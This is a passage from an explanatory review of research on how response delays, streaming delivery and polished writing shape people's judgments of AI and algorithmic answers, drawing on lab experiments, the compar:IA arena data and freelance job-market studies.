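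The display seems to do more than show people how widely the site searched. Buell and Norton showed some people a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with no display. These people gave higher estimates of how many places the site had searched than people who watched the display (53 against 28), but they valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13). In another experiment, the site claimed to have searched either 3 places or 36, and the number made no reliable difference to how much people valued the service. The display seemed to help more when the number was 36, but with 116 participants the experiment was too small to settle whether the amount of work matters.

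Buell and Norton argue that a display makes the site seem to be working hard for customers, who feel grateful and so value the service more. People's answers fit that sequence, but they reported effort, gratitude and value in the same survey, so the answers can't show which came first. The gratitude questions also covered how positive people felt towards the company, which is close to how much they valued it.

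Visible effort helped only when the result was acceptable. In the last experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that found each of them a "perfect match", whose photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. When the photograph was attractive, people who watched a 15-second search rated the site at 4.06, compared with 3.34 from those who got the match instantly, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the photograph was unattractive, the rating fell from 3.24 for an instant match to 2.47 after a 15-second search and 2.10 after a 30-second search.

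People can judge a photograph at a glance, so they knew when the effort had been wasted. They often can't judge a tax calculation or a legal argument as quickly, so a show of effort might make a bad answer seem more valuable.

### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

People may interpret a machine's delay quite differently when they can't see it working. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, participants imagined they were admissions officers and received predictions of how well students would do at university, from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm. A short phrase, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", described how long each prediction took. Everyone saw three fast predictions and three slow ones and rated how accurate they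 thought each was. The second study used sales forecasts and gave an actual figure for each product.

In both studies, people thought a colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than the fast ones, and thought the reverse about the algorithm's. The third study repeated the sales task with 486 people and produced these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow | Change when slow |
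|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 | +1.51 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 | −0.22 |

Being slow lowered the algorithm's average rating by only about a fifth of a point, while being fast lowered the colleague's by a point and a half. Three of the four averages are close together, and only the fast colleague's is much lower. This study also reminded people of the timing by asking how accurate the prediction was given the "delayed" or "quick" response. That may have enlarged the differences, although studies without the reminder found effects in the same direction.

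The third study also tested why the source mattered. Before rating a prediction's accuracy, people rated how much effort had gone into it. Efendić and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of slowness into a part that runs through perceived effort and a remainder:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + a \times b$$

Here *a* is how much more effort people perceive in a slow prediction than in a fast one, and *b* is how much their accuracy rating rises with each extra point of perceived effort. For colleagues, both were positive, and their product accounted for the whole advantage of slow predictions. For the algorithm, *a* was also positive, because people thought it had worked harder when it was slow. But *b* was about zero, so the extra perceived effort did not raise its accuracy rating.

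This explains why slowness didn't help the algorithm, but not why it did slight harm. If *a* × *b* is about zero, almost all of the 0.22-point loss must come from the direct effect, which the analysis doesn't explain. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people might take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this. The analysis also relies on correlations between ratings, because they did not vary perceived effort separately from speed.

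### How much does difficulty explain?

Efendić and colleagues explain that effort counts only for people because the task seems harder for them. In the third study, 81% of those asked about a human said that predicting sales was difficult, while 79% of those asked about an algorithm said that it was easy. On this account, a slow colleague seems to be giving a hard problem the thought it needs, but an algorithm gains nothing by taking a long time over an easy calculation. If so, slowness should improve people's opinion of an algorithm when the task seems hard for it.

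The fourth study tested this twice, with 100 people each time, by telling them how hard each prediction was. An easy prediction came with nine or ten pieces of information about the student or employee, and a very difficult one came with only one or two. As expected, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the task was hard. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one test and about equally accurate in the other.

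Difficulty seems to matter, but so does something else about people and machines. In both versions, people knew how hard the task was and still rated colleagues higher for slow predictions. Their ratings of the algorithm did not change reliably with speed and leaned slightly towards fast predictions. If difficulty were the whole explanation, this difference between colleagues and the algorithm should have disappeared once people knew how hard the task was.

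The test was also imperfect because the "difficult" predictions were based on only one or two facts. Such a forecast is less trustworthy whether a person or a computer makes it, and people did rate these predictions as much less accurate. People who say a task is hard for a computer may mean something quite different from a shortage of data.

Efendić and colleagues report an additional study in their supplementary material. When they described the source as having average expertise, people judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones, whether they came from an algorithm or a human. When they described the source as an expert, speed made no difference. The penalty for slow algorithms therefore does not hold across all their studies.

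### One slow answer, or slow beside fast

Someone who receives a single answer from an unfamiliar algorithm may not know how long it should take, but most people have a better sense of how long a colleague needs. Efendić and colleagues looked at the first prediction each person saw in the studies that mixed fast and slow ones. People judged a slow first prediction to be more accurate than a fast one when it came from a human, but speed made no difference when it came from an algorithm.

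Their fifth study gave a somewhat different result. In it, 236 people saw real forecasts of twelve matches in the Championship, the second tier of English football, and were told that an algorithm had produced them all either quickly or slowly. People rated the slow algorithm lower from the first match (4.33 against 4.77), and by the twelfth the gap had grown (3.96 against 4.74). Ratings of the fast algorithm hardly changed, so repeated delays seem to have gradually lowered people's opinion of the slow one.

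In the sixth study, people also said they were more inclined to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague after a slow prediction (3.90) than after a fast one (3.48). A separate group told nothing about timing averaged 3.54, close to the figure for fast predictions, so people seem to have penalized the algorithm for being slow rather than rewarded it for being fast.

In the seventh study, 200 people chose three of twelve football forecasts to bet on, earning five pence for each one that came true. A random draw decided whether each forecast appeared to have taken about one to three seconds or about eleven to thirteen, so the times didn't indicate which forecasts would be right. Even so, participants chose fast forecasts 63.5% of the time. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew the league better. People may rely more on speed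 when they know less about the subject, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

None of the participants in these seven studies experienced a delay. Six studies described the timing in words, and the seventh gave it in seconds. A phrase such as "after an extended period of time" draws attention to the delay and may make people suspect that something went wrong, while a real wait can bore people or give them time to think. Most people also consider forecasting from data easy for a computer, but they may not think the same of the questions they ask a chatbot. In Tan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where people did wait, the quickest answers seemed the least thoughtful.

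The table lists what these findings predict people will infer from a slow answer when they can't see any work being done. The last row is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that difficulty matters more than whether the source is a person or a machine.

| Source | Task seems | What people see | Likely inference from slowness | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Hard | One answer, or slow beside fast | More care, so a better answer | Efendić and colleagues; Kupor and colleagues |
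| Person | Easy | One answer | Doubt or overthinking, so a worse answer | Brennan and Williams; Kupor and colleagues |
| Machine | Easy | Slow beside fast | A slightly worse answer | Efendić and colleagues |
| Machine | Easy | One answer | Little or nothing at first, but a worse opinion if delays continue | Efendić and colleagues |
| Machine | Hard | Slow beside fast | A better answer | Efendić and colleagues, with mixed results |

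## Does a slow AI answer seem better or worse than a fast one?

Whether a slow answer seems better or worse seems to depend on which part of the wait is long. When people wait for a chatbot themselves, rather than read a description of a delay, a pause before the first word can make its answers seem slightly more thoughtful. In simple service chats, though, a long pause lowers satisfaction. An answer that appears all at once gets far fewer votes than the same answer shown gradually. Once an answer has started to appear, taking longer to finish it doesn't measurably improve people's opinion of it, and very long waits make people less likely to ask anything else.

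### A pause before the first word

Tan and colleagues recruited 240 Americans who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three short tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the standard model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist. Each person was assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of an answer, which stayed the same for all three tasks. At the end, they rated the assistant once on seven scales from 1 to 7.

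People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds. Each of these ratings rose by about 0.3 standard deviations between 2 and 9 seconds, slightly less than the average effect of repetition on belief. The difference in usefulness ratings between 2 and 20 seconds was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract implies that people found the 2-second answers less useful.

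The delay made no reliable difference to the other five ratings, including trustworthiness. With seven ratings to test, one or two can easily look significant by chance. After the usual correction for multiple tests, the usefulness result (*p* = 0.028) would no longer be significant, and the thoughtfulness result (*p* = 0.007) would be borderline.

People also used the assistant in much the same way whatever the delay, even if the slower answers impressed them. They sent about as many prompts and copied the assistant's text about as often, and they did not report more frustration or effort with longer delays.

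Many people did not notice the delay. Only 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed one, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical fault. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had dropped.

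One weakness of the experiment could matter with effects this small. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those with usable records, because network trouble and similar problems had made their typical delay more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of slack in the fastest group and 4 seconds in the slowest, so it may have removed more people with poor connections from the fast group. If so, the groups may no longer be comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random.

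The other weakness is that GPT-4o wrote its answers live, in response to whatever each person typed. The model was the same in every condition, but the output was not identical, contrary to a report in WSN, New York University's student newspaper. One participant in the 20-second group described packing as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid waiting again. Fuller prompts could have drawn better answers, which would justify part of the slow assistant's higher rating. Only 12 people described changing their approach in ways like this, so better prompts probably don't explain the whole difference, but they can't be ruled out as a factor.

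Felicia Tan, the lead researcher, told WSN that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is just by slowing it down. The ratings support a narrower claim, because the delay did not make people trust the assistant more or think it understood the task better.

### Slow hotel clerks and slow characters

In simpler conversations, a long pause does more harm. In *From Seconds to Sentiments*, Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) showed 214 university students a recorded chat in which a customer booked a hotel room through a chatbot that replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds. Average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies and 5.62 for the 5-second delay, but 4.40 for the 20-second delay.

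Some students saw animated dots while the chatbot prepared its reply. With the dots, satisfaction after a 20-second delay was 5.45, nearly as high as for instant replies. The dots made no reliable difference at shorter delays. Kim and colleagues think the dots made the chatbot feel more like a person, and people expect a person to need time to type. The dots could also have reassured students that the chatbot was still working.

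The same team found that when the customer was complaining about unexpected charges, the effect of a delay depended on the chatbot's tone. If the chatbot replied plainly, students were less willing to use one like it after long delays than after instant replies (3.25 against 4.43). But if it expressed sympathy, a 5-second delay made them more willing. A sympathetic message that appears instantly may look automatic, which would fit the idea that people want the pause to suit the reply.

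Participants in these two experiments watched a video rather than waiting for an answer of their own. The booking chat video lasted 52 seconds in the instant version and just over three minutes in the slowest, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been boredom with the video.

Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 participants in virtual reality talk aloud with nine AI characters, including a shop manager, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. The characters began to reply after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign of activity during the pause, participants rated them as less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. Asked to name their favourite character, 31 of the 54 participants chose one that had begun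 to reply after 1.5 seconds.

The competence rating measures more than competence, because participants had to agree or disagree with a single statement that a character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A slow character is less interactive, even if its answers are just as good. Some characters filled the pause by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made them seem quicker to respond after the two longer delays, but not reliably more competent.

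Older research on computers and chatbots is just as mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Moon, in which information was more persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds than after a shorter or longer one. They also cite Holtgraves and colleagues (2007), who found that a chatbot seemed more conscientious when it replied after 1 second than after 10.

Experience with chatbots may explain some of the disagreement. In a laboratory experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a short delay made a customer-service chatbot feel more like human contact to people who had never used one, but less so to people who had. Both groups felt much the same about the delayed chatbot, but the instant one felt artificial to newcomers and normal to experienced users. If experience does matter in this way, results from before ChatGPT may be a poor guide to what people expect now.

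### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

The strongest evidence that delivery affects judgment comes from compar:IA, the French site that sometimes replayed stored answers. It kept up to five recent answers for each combination of model and opening question, and deleted them if nobody asked that model the same question within 48 hours. When a new visitor's question matched, the site made a separate random draw for each of the two models.

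The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so their code split the stored text into about fifteen pieces and paused after each. A flaw in how the server read the two answers cut those pauses short. This accidentally created a large experiment on delivery, in which half of all replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same set of questions took a median of 4.3 seconds.

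Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of a replay with an equation of this form:

$$W = \beta\,(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) + \text{adjustments} + \text{error}$$

*W* is 1 if the left-hand answer won the vote and 0 if the right-hand one did. Each *R* is 1 for a replayed answer and 0 for a new one. The bracket is 1 when only the left answer was a replay, −1 when only the right one was, and 0 when both were replays or both were new. *β* is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the site replays it. The adjustments account for the question, the two models and the week, because some questions came up much more often than others and the site replayed answers more often from early April.

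The estimated loss was 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 34, based on 1,005 votes that named a winner. Replays won 22% of the 474 votes that compared a replay with a new answer. When both answers were replays, the left-hand one won 49% of the time, as expected if the loss comes from delivery.

This comparison involves different texts by the same model, so the stored answers could have been worse. But 265 texts received votes in both forms, and the same words still did far better when streamed (57% against 29%). This second comparison is weaker in another way, because a replay always comes later than the original (typically by about an hour) and the random draw did not decide every appearance. Neither comparison has the other's weakness, and they give similar results.

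The effect is large among people who picked a winner, but most visitors didn't pick one. Across all conversations, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised its chance of losing by 2.3 percentage points, from 11.0%. Some visitors may not have noticed or cared how the answers arrived, and a ranking that uses only votes that pick a winner leaves them out.

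### Fault found with identical words

Voters on compar:IA can explain their choice by labelling an answer, for example as "complete" or "superficial". Chen and colleagues found that, for identical texts, voters were 23 points less likely to call the replayed version complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters thus judged answers more harshly when they were shown all at once, whereas Termignon and colleagues, who run the site, had suggested that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

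A text doesn't become less accurate when it appears faster, so voters were blaming the content for the speed of its delivery. It is less clear whether they believed the labels they chose. Voters pick labels when they vote, and someone who vaguely dislikes an answer may pick "incorrect" to justify the vote without doubting any particular statement in it.

Several simpler explanations do not fit the results. The loss was still 24.7 points after Chen and colleagues removed questions that depended on the date, whose stored answers could have become outdated. Replays did not change how many visitors voted. Even under pessimistic assumptions about which visitors chose to vote, the estimated loss in decisive votes was at least 29 points, or at least about 20 after allowing for sampling error.

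An answer that appears at once seems to be penalized more when the one beside it is visibly being written, but some of the penalty remains when neither is being written. Visitors can also give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Chen and colleagues could look at conversations in which both answers were replays. New answers shown side by side got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for replays beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for replays beside another replay.

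Voters might also favour whichever answer finishes last, because it is freshest in their minds. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because, when both answers were streamed, the one that finished later did not win more often. This test is fairly weak on its own, since an answer that is complete from the start differs from one that finishes a few seconds early. The thumbs results are more convincing, because pairs of replays received fewer thumbs-up even though both answers had finished almost immediately.

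The experiment covers only questions that several visitors asked in the same words, and the ten most common account for 62% of its answers. Many of the questions were short, and many of the site's visitors are school or university students. A lawyer who asks a long, unusual question may react differently to an instant answer. The penalty looked larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), but the estimate for short answers was imprecise and a more careful test found no reliable trend.

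Chen and colleagues also had to work out from incomplete public records which answers the site could have replayed. They left out the roughly 6% of replays that had no earlier answer on file. Stricter rules about which answers to count hardly changed the result, so the incomplete records are a smaller worry than the narrow range of questions.

### Streaming that takes longer

If gradual text does better than instant text, slower text might do better still. Chen and colleagues tested this on 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new and streamed. They defined an answer's slowness as how much longer it took than usual for an answer of the same length, with the same amount of reasoning, from the same model.

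A slow answer may still differ from a fast one in what it contains. Chen and colleagues therefore used congestion, which they measured as how slow the same model was for *other* visitors that day. A busy day at the company running a model slows all of its answers, whatever a particular visitor has asked. If outcomes change along with congestion, waiting is the likely reason. Economists call this an instrumental variable, and in its simplest form the calculation is a ratio:

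$$\text{effect of waiting} = \frac{\text{effect of congestion on the outcome}}{\text{effect of congestion on the wait}}$$

Take the chance that a visitor asks a second question. One unit of congestion lowered it by 1.8 percentage points and made answers 0.94 units slower. Dividing the first number by the second gives a loss of about 2 points for each unit of slowness. (The units are logarithmic, so one unit means taking about 2.7 times as long.)

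The method works only if congestion affects visitors just by making them wait. This is probably close to true, but answers contained slightly less reasoning on congested days, and a blocked server can make the whole page sluggish.

Chen and colleagues found no detectable effect of slowness on votes. Their main estimate for doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points, so a large reward for slow streaming is unlikely, but a moderate penalty is still possible. When the researchers did not adjust for which model appeared on the left, slower answers did lose votes.

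These votes are poor evidence about the pause that Tan and colleagues studied, because on compar:IA a slow start by one model delays both answers.

### Waiting and the next question

The share of visitors who asked a follow-up question fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points with each doubling of the wait, but the decline was uneven. Visitors were about equally likely to continue across the fastest 80% of conversations, with speed measured relative to the usual time for such answers. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was nearly two minutes, they were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

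The overall pattern is clear, but the estimate based on congestion alone is barely distinguishable from zero. Day-to-day changes in congestion typically added only about 10% to the wait.

Chen and colleagues found a similar loss in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. Across nearly 4.4 million replies, people were less likely to send another message after a slow one. Because people who log on at busy times, when service is slower, may differ from other users, Chen and colleagues compared different models in use during the same hour. In that comparison, each unit of slowness lowered the chance of another message by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

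The WildChat result is less consistent than its size suggests. The loss was clear for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and for replies later in a conversation. For more advanced models and for first replies, the congestion-based estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. Most of the drop came between the fastest replies and slightly slower ones, whereas on compar:IA it came at the slow end.

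In Tan and colleagues' experiment, even a 20-second delay did not reduce the number of prompts participants sent. But those participants had agreed to finish three tasks for pay, while visitors to compar:IA and WildChat could leave whenever they liked. People also stop when they have what they came for, but that would explain why they stopped more often after slow answers only if those answers were also more complete.

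### Putting the results together

Many of these findings look contradictory only because the experiments changed different parts of the wait.

| What differed | Source | Same text each time? | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the first word, creative and advice tasks | Tan and colleagues | No | Slightly more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
| Pause before each reply, hotel booking | Kim and colleagues | Yes | Less satisfaction at 20 seconds, unless dots showed activity |
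| Pause before speaking, virtual reality | Maslych and colleagues | No | Less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5 |
| Text all at once instead of gradually | Chen and colleagues | Yes, for 265 texts | Far fewer votes |
| Total time of a streamed answer | Chen and colleagues | No | No measurable change in votes |

Experiments on pauses have produced conflicting results, perhaps partly because some tasks seem harder than others. Efendić and colleagues found that people are more forgiving of a slow machine when the task seems hard. A long pause suggests that something has gone wrong when the task seems easy, such as booking a room or returning a shirt, but it may look like care when the task is weighing up a career change. Nobody has tested this by directly varying the difficulty of a chatbot's task. Tan and colleagues found no difference between creative and advice tasks in how the delay affected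 ratings, but both kinds were fairly open-ended.

Signs of activity may also matter. The dots in the hotel chat removed most of the harm of a 20-second delay, and Tan and colleagues' chatbot showed a pulsing cursor while people waited. The cursor may have kept a long pause from looking like a fault, which would help explain why a 20-second wait did so little harm in their experiment.

Difficulty explains the French replays less well. If people expect easy questions to be easy for a machine, an instant answer about the capital of France should seem normal. Yet instant answers lost on a site where short, simple questions were common.

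People may mark down very fast answers but otherwise not care about speed. This would fit the results for replays, which did worse when they took 0.3 seconds, and for streaming, which did no better when it took longer than usual. It would also fit Tan and colleagues' finding that perceived thoughtfulness rose between 2 and 9 seconds and then levelled off. But their 2-second answers still took several more seconds to appear in full, so the two experiments may have measured different, similar-looking reactions.

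The disagreement leads to different design advice. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow some answers down, although they warn that this could mislead users about how much work the AI has done. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful, because delay did not earn answers more votes in their data and users asked fewer follow-up questions after long waits. They do think that sites should try replaying stored answers at a readable pace, but they want to know whether this would help users or only improve their opinion of the answer.

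### Effort or easier reading?

There are two main explanations for why gradual text does better. One is that people see an answer being written and give it credit for the effort, as they did with the travel site that showed its searches. The other is that text is easier to follow when it arrives at a comfortable pace, while people tend to skim a block that appears all at once.

Some evidence suggests that ratings depend partly on how easy the text is to read as it appears. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) describes an experiment with AI writing tools in which the same texts appeared at different speeds. People rated the text highest at a medium pace, slightly faster than average reading speed, and lower when it appeared faster or slower, although the researchers had expected speed to make no difference to judgments of quality. People also found the medium pace the most comfortable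 to read. If they had judged only by visible effort, they should have rated the slowest text at least as highly.

However, the way the text appeared accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Some of the texts also appeared backwards or in random order, which would annoy almost any reader. An effect this small seems unlikely to explain why replays lost so heavily, unless side-by-side comparison makes it much stronger.

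Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line. People seemed to feel more immersed with the word-by-word version, but the advantage shrank when they needed to understand the content. That fits poorly with the idea that gradual text helps comprehension, since the benefit should then have been greatest when comprehension mattered.

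The French records can't separate the two explanations because a replayed answer appeared both sooner and all at once, so readers couldn't follow it as it arrived. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which every reader gets the same answer and waits the same total time. Some would see the text appear at a readable pace, and others would see most of it arrive in a burst at the end. The experimenters would also tell half of each group that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model has done.

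Telling people about the software should weaken their preference for gradual text if they prefer it because it looks like effort, but not if they prefer it because it is easier to follow, since the text is just as comfortable to read as before. Both reasons could apply, in which case the preference would shrink but not disappear.

Chen and colleagues would also ask readers how likely a specific, checkable claim in the answer is to be correct before asking for any overall opinion. The experimenters would know whether each claim was true. The responses would show whether instant delivery makes people doubt what they read or whether they just give "incorrect" as a convenient reason for their vote.

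## Are speed and polish ever good evidence of competence?

How quickly an answer arrives and how polished it is can both be evidence of competence. Good writing can go with sound knowledge, and AI models that take longer are often more accurate. Whether either cue is valid depends on who wrote the answers and which answers the reader is comparing.

### The case for trusting what reads easily

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are usually justified in taking ease of processing as a sign of truth. They borrow their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable mental process. They count a process as reliable if it gives the right answer more often than chance. Their argument has four premises:

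1. Meeting a statement repeatedly makes it easier to process.
2. This happens equally with true and false statements, as long as the person doesn't know which is which.
3. Most of the statements that a person has met before are true.
4. People lean towards "true" when a statement is easy to process.

They combine the first three using Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely something is in the light of evidence:

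$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". By the second premise, true and false statements are equally likely to become fluent, so those two probabilities cancel and the right-hand side simplifies to *P*(true). If 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, then 90% of the ones that feel easy are also true.

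The fourth premise determines how much people gain from the cue. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged statements they had seen half an hour earlier and called 59% of them true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and suppose that 90% of familiar statements are true. People would then be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58), only slightly better than chance. Someone who called every familiar statement true would be right 90% of the time.

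The research on repetition supports the first and fourth premises. The third is plausible but unmeasured. Reber and Unkelbach point out that the Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any particular false one. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. One study found errors in less than 2% of the cancer information on both Wikipedia and a professional database. But reference works are a favourable sample, and Reber and Unkelbach accept that the premise can fail in advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat falsehoods on purpose.

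If true and false statements become equally fluent, as the second premise assumes, fluency can't help anyone tell them apart. It indicates only that the person has probably encountered the statement before, and the 90% comes entirely from how much of what the person encounters is true. Reber and Unkelbach think this premise may be too cautious, because false statements might fit less well with what people know and so be harder to process. In that case, fluency would be a better cue to truth than they claim.

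A reviewer of their paper calculated an example of the opposite situation. Suppose that only one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements become fluent but only one in a thousand false ones do. Fluency then raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, which still fails the better-than-chance standard. How informative a cue is therefore doesn't determine whether belief is justified.

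The argument doesn't fit AI answers well, because they are easy to read due to how they are written rather than because their claims have been repeated. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that a similar analysis could cover other sources of ease, such as coherence, but language models can write coherently even when what they write is false. In a related objection to using language models to play people in social simulations, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that believable dialogue doesn't show that a model makes decisions as people do.

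### When almost every answer is polished

An invented example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose people and an AI each write 100 answers, and each get 60 right. The people polish 70% of their correct answers and 30% of their wrong ones, perhaps because those who know the subject also write about it more clearly. The AI polishes 98% of its correct answers and 96% of its wrong ones.

| | Human answers | AI answers |
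|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 42 | 58.8 |
| Polished and wrong | 12 | 38.4 |
| Rough and correct | 18 | 1.2 |
| Rough and wrong | 28 | 1.6 |
| Share of polished answers that are correct | 78% | 60% |
| Share of rough answers that are correct | 39% | 43% |

A reader who sees that a human answer is polished can raise the chance that it is correct from 60% to 78%. For a polished AI answer, the chance stays at about 60%. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of polish among correct answers divided by the rate among incorrect ones. A ratio of 1 means that polish provides no information about correctness. The ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, for the people and 98/96, or about 1.02, for the AI.

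Rough AI answers are still a warning sign in this example, because only 43% of them are correct. But people will rarely see one, because fewer than 3% of AI answers are rough.

The AI's polish also makes human polish weaker evidence of competence if readers can't tell who wrote what. Among the combined 200 answers, a polished one is correct 67% of the time, so a person who writes well because she knows the subject gets less credit for it than before.

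People need not distrust polished AI answers. If an AI is right 95% of the time, its polished answers will be right about 95% of the time too, so a reader has good reason to believe them. That reason is the AI's record, and the polish adds almost nothing to it.

### Scientific papers and job applications

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI has weakened the link between prose and quality in scientific writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To find papers written with AI help, they compared the wording of abstracts with older abstracts written by people and with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured prose complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints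 posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to have been accepted somewhere, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to have been. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal with promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, so it doesn't depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

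The study can't show that AI caused the reversal, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can miss authors who heavily edited the AI's text, and authors with weaker results may have relied on AI more. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding artificial, which would make acceptance a poorer measure of quality for AI-assisted papers. The result applies to prose that sounds learned rather than prose that is easy to read, since long words and sentences usually make a text harder to read.

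Job applications allow a closer look at whether the writing predicts good work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short contracts. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job advertisement. Evidence that the applicant had read and understood the advertisement counted double, and applicants who had pasted in an old proposal got no credit for it.

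Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $25.67. Asking prices averaged about $149. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same difference in score was equivalent to a $14.85 price cut.

Employers had good reason to value proposals in the earlier period. Among 8,185 hires, each extra point for a proposal was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among 1,659 hires in the later period, the difference was zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Employers still gave some weight to proposals that no longer predicted a good result. These figures cover only workers who were hired, and an employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal has probably seen other merits.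 Galdin and Silbert think this makes the earlier link look weaker than it was.

In the illustration above, polish stops being useful because nearly every answer has it. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, proposal scores varied more after AI arrived than before, but their link to applicants' effort changed. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write scored higher, but among those written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. The time an applicant spent still predicted success on the job about as well as before, but employers couldn't see it.

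Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before AI. These figures are an economic model's predictions for an extreme case. In the real market, proposals still revealed something about ability.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million cover letters on the same site in the months around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, perhaps because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, although some of those applicants may have used other AI programs. Employers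 relied more on applicants' past work instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and contact rose by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Knowing where a text came from may restore some of its value as evidence of competence. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most, which made letters a poorer guide to ability. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

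### Slower models and harder questions

Whether a longer wait goes with a better answer depends on what the reader compares. This table uses invented figures for two AI models that answer the same questions, half easy and half hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 5 seconds, 80% correct | 10 seconds, 40% correct | 7.5 seconds, 60% correct |
| Slow model | 30 seconds, 95% correct | 90 seconds, 70% correct | 60 seconds, 82.5% correct |

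The slow model is more accurate on both kinds of question. But each model is less accurate on the questions that take it longer, because those are the hard ones.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Models trained to reason at length usually beat ordinary versions of the same models. Setting OpenAI's gpt-oss 20b and 120b to reason more also improved their results on nearly every set. But the models tended to write more on questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues conclude that hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the errors. Similarly, patients who spend longer in hospital are often in worse health, even though the treatment may be helping them.

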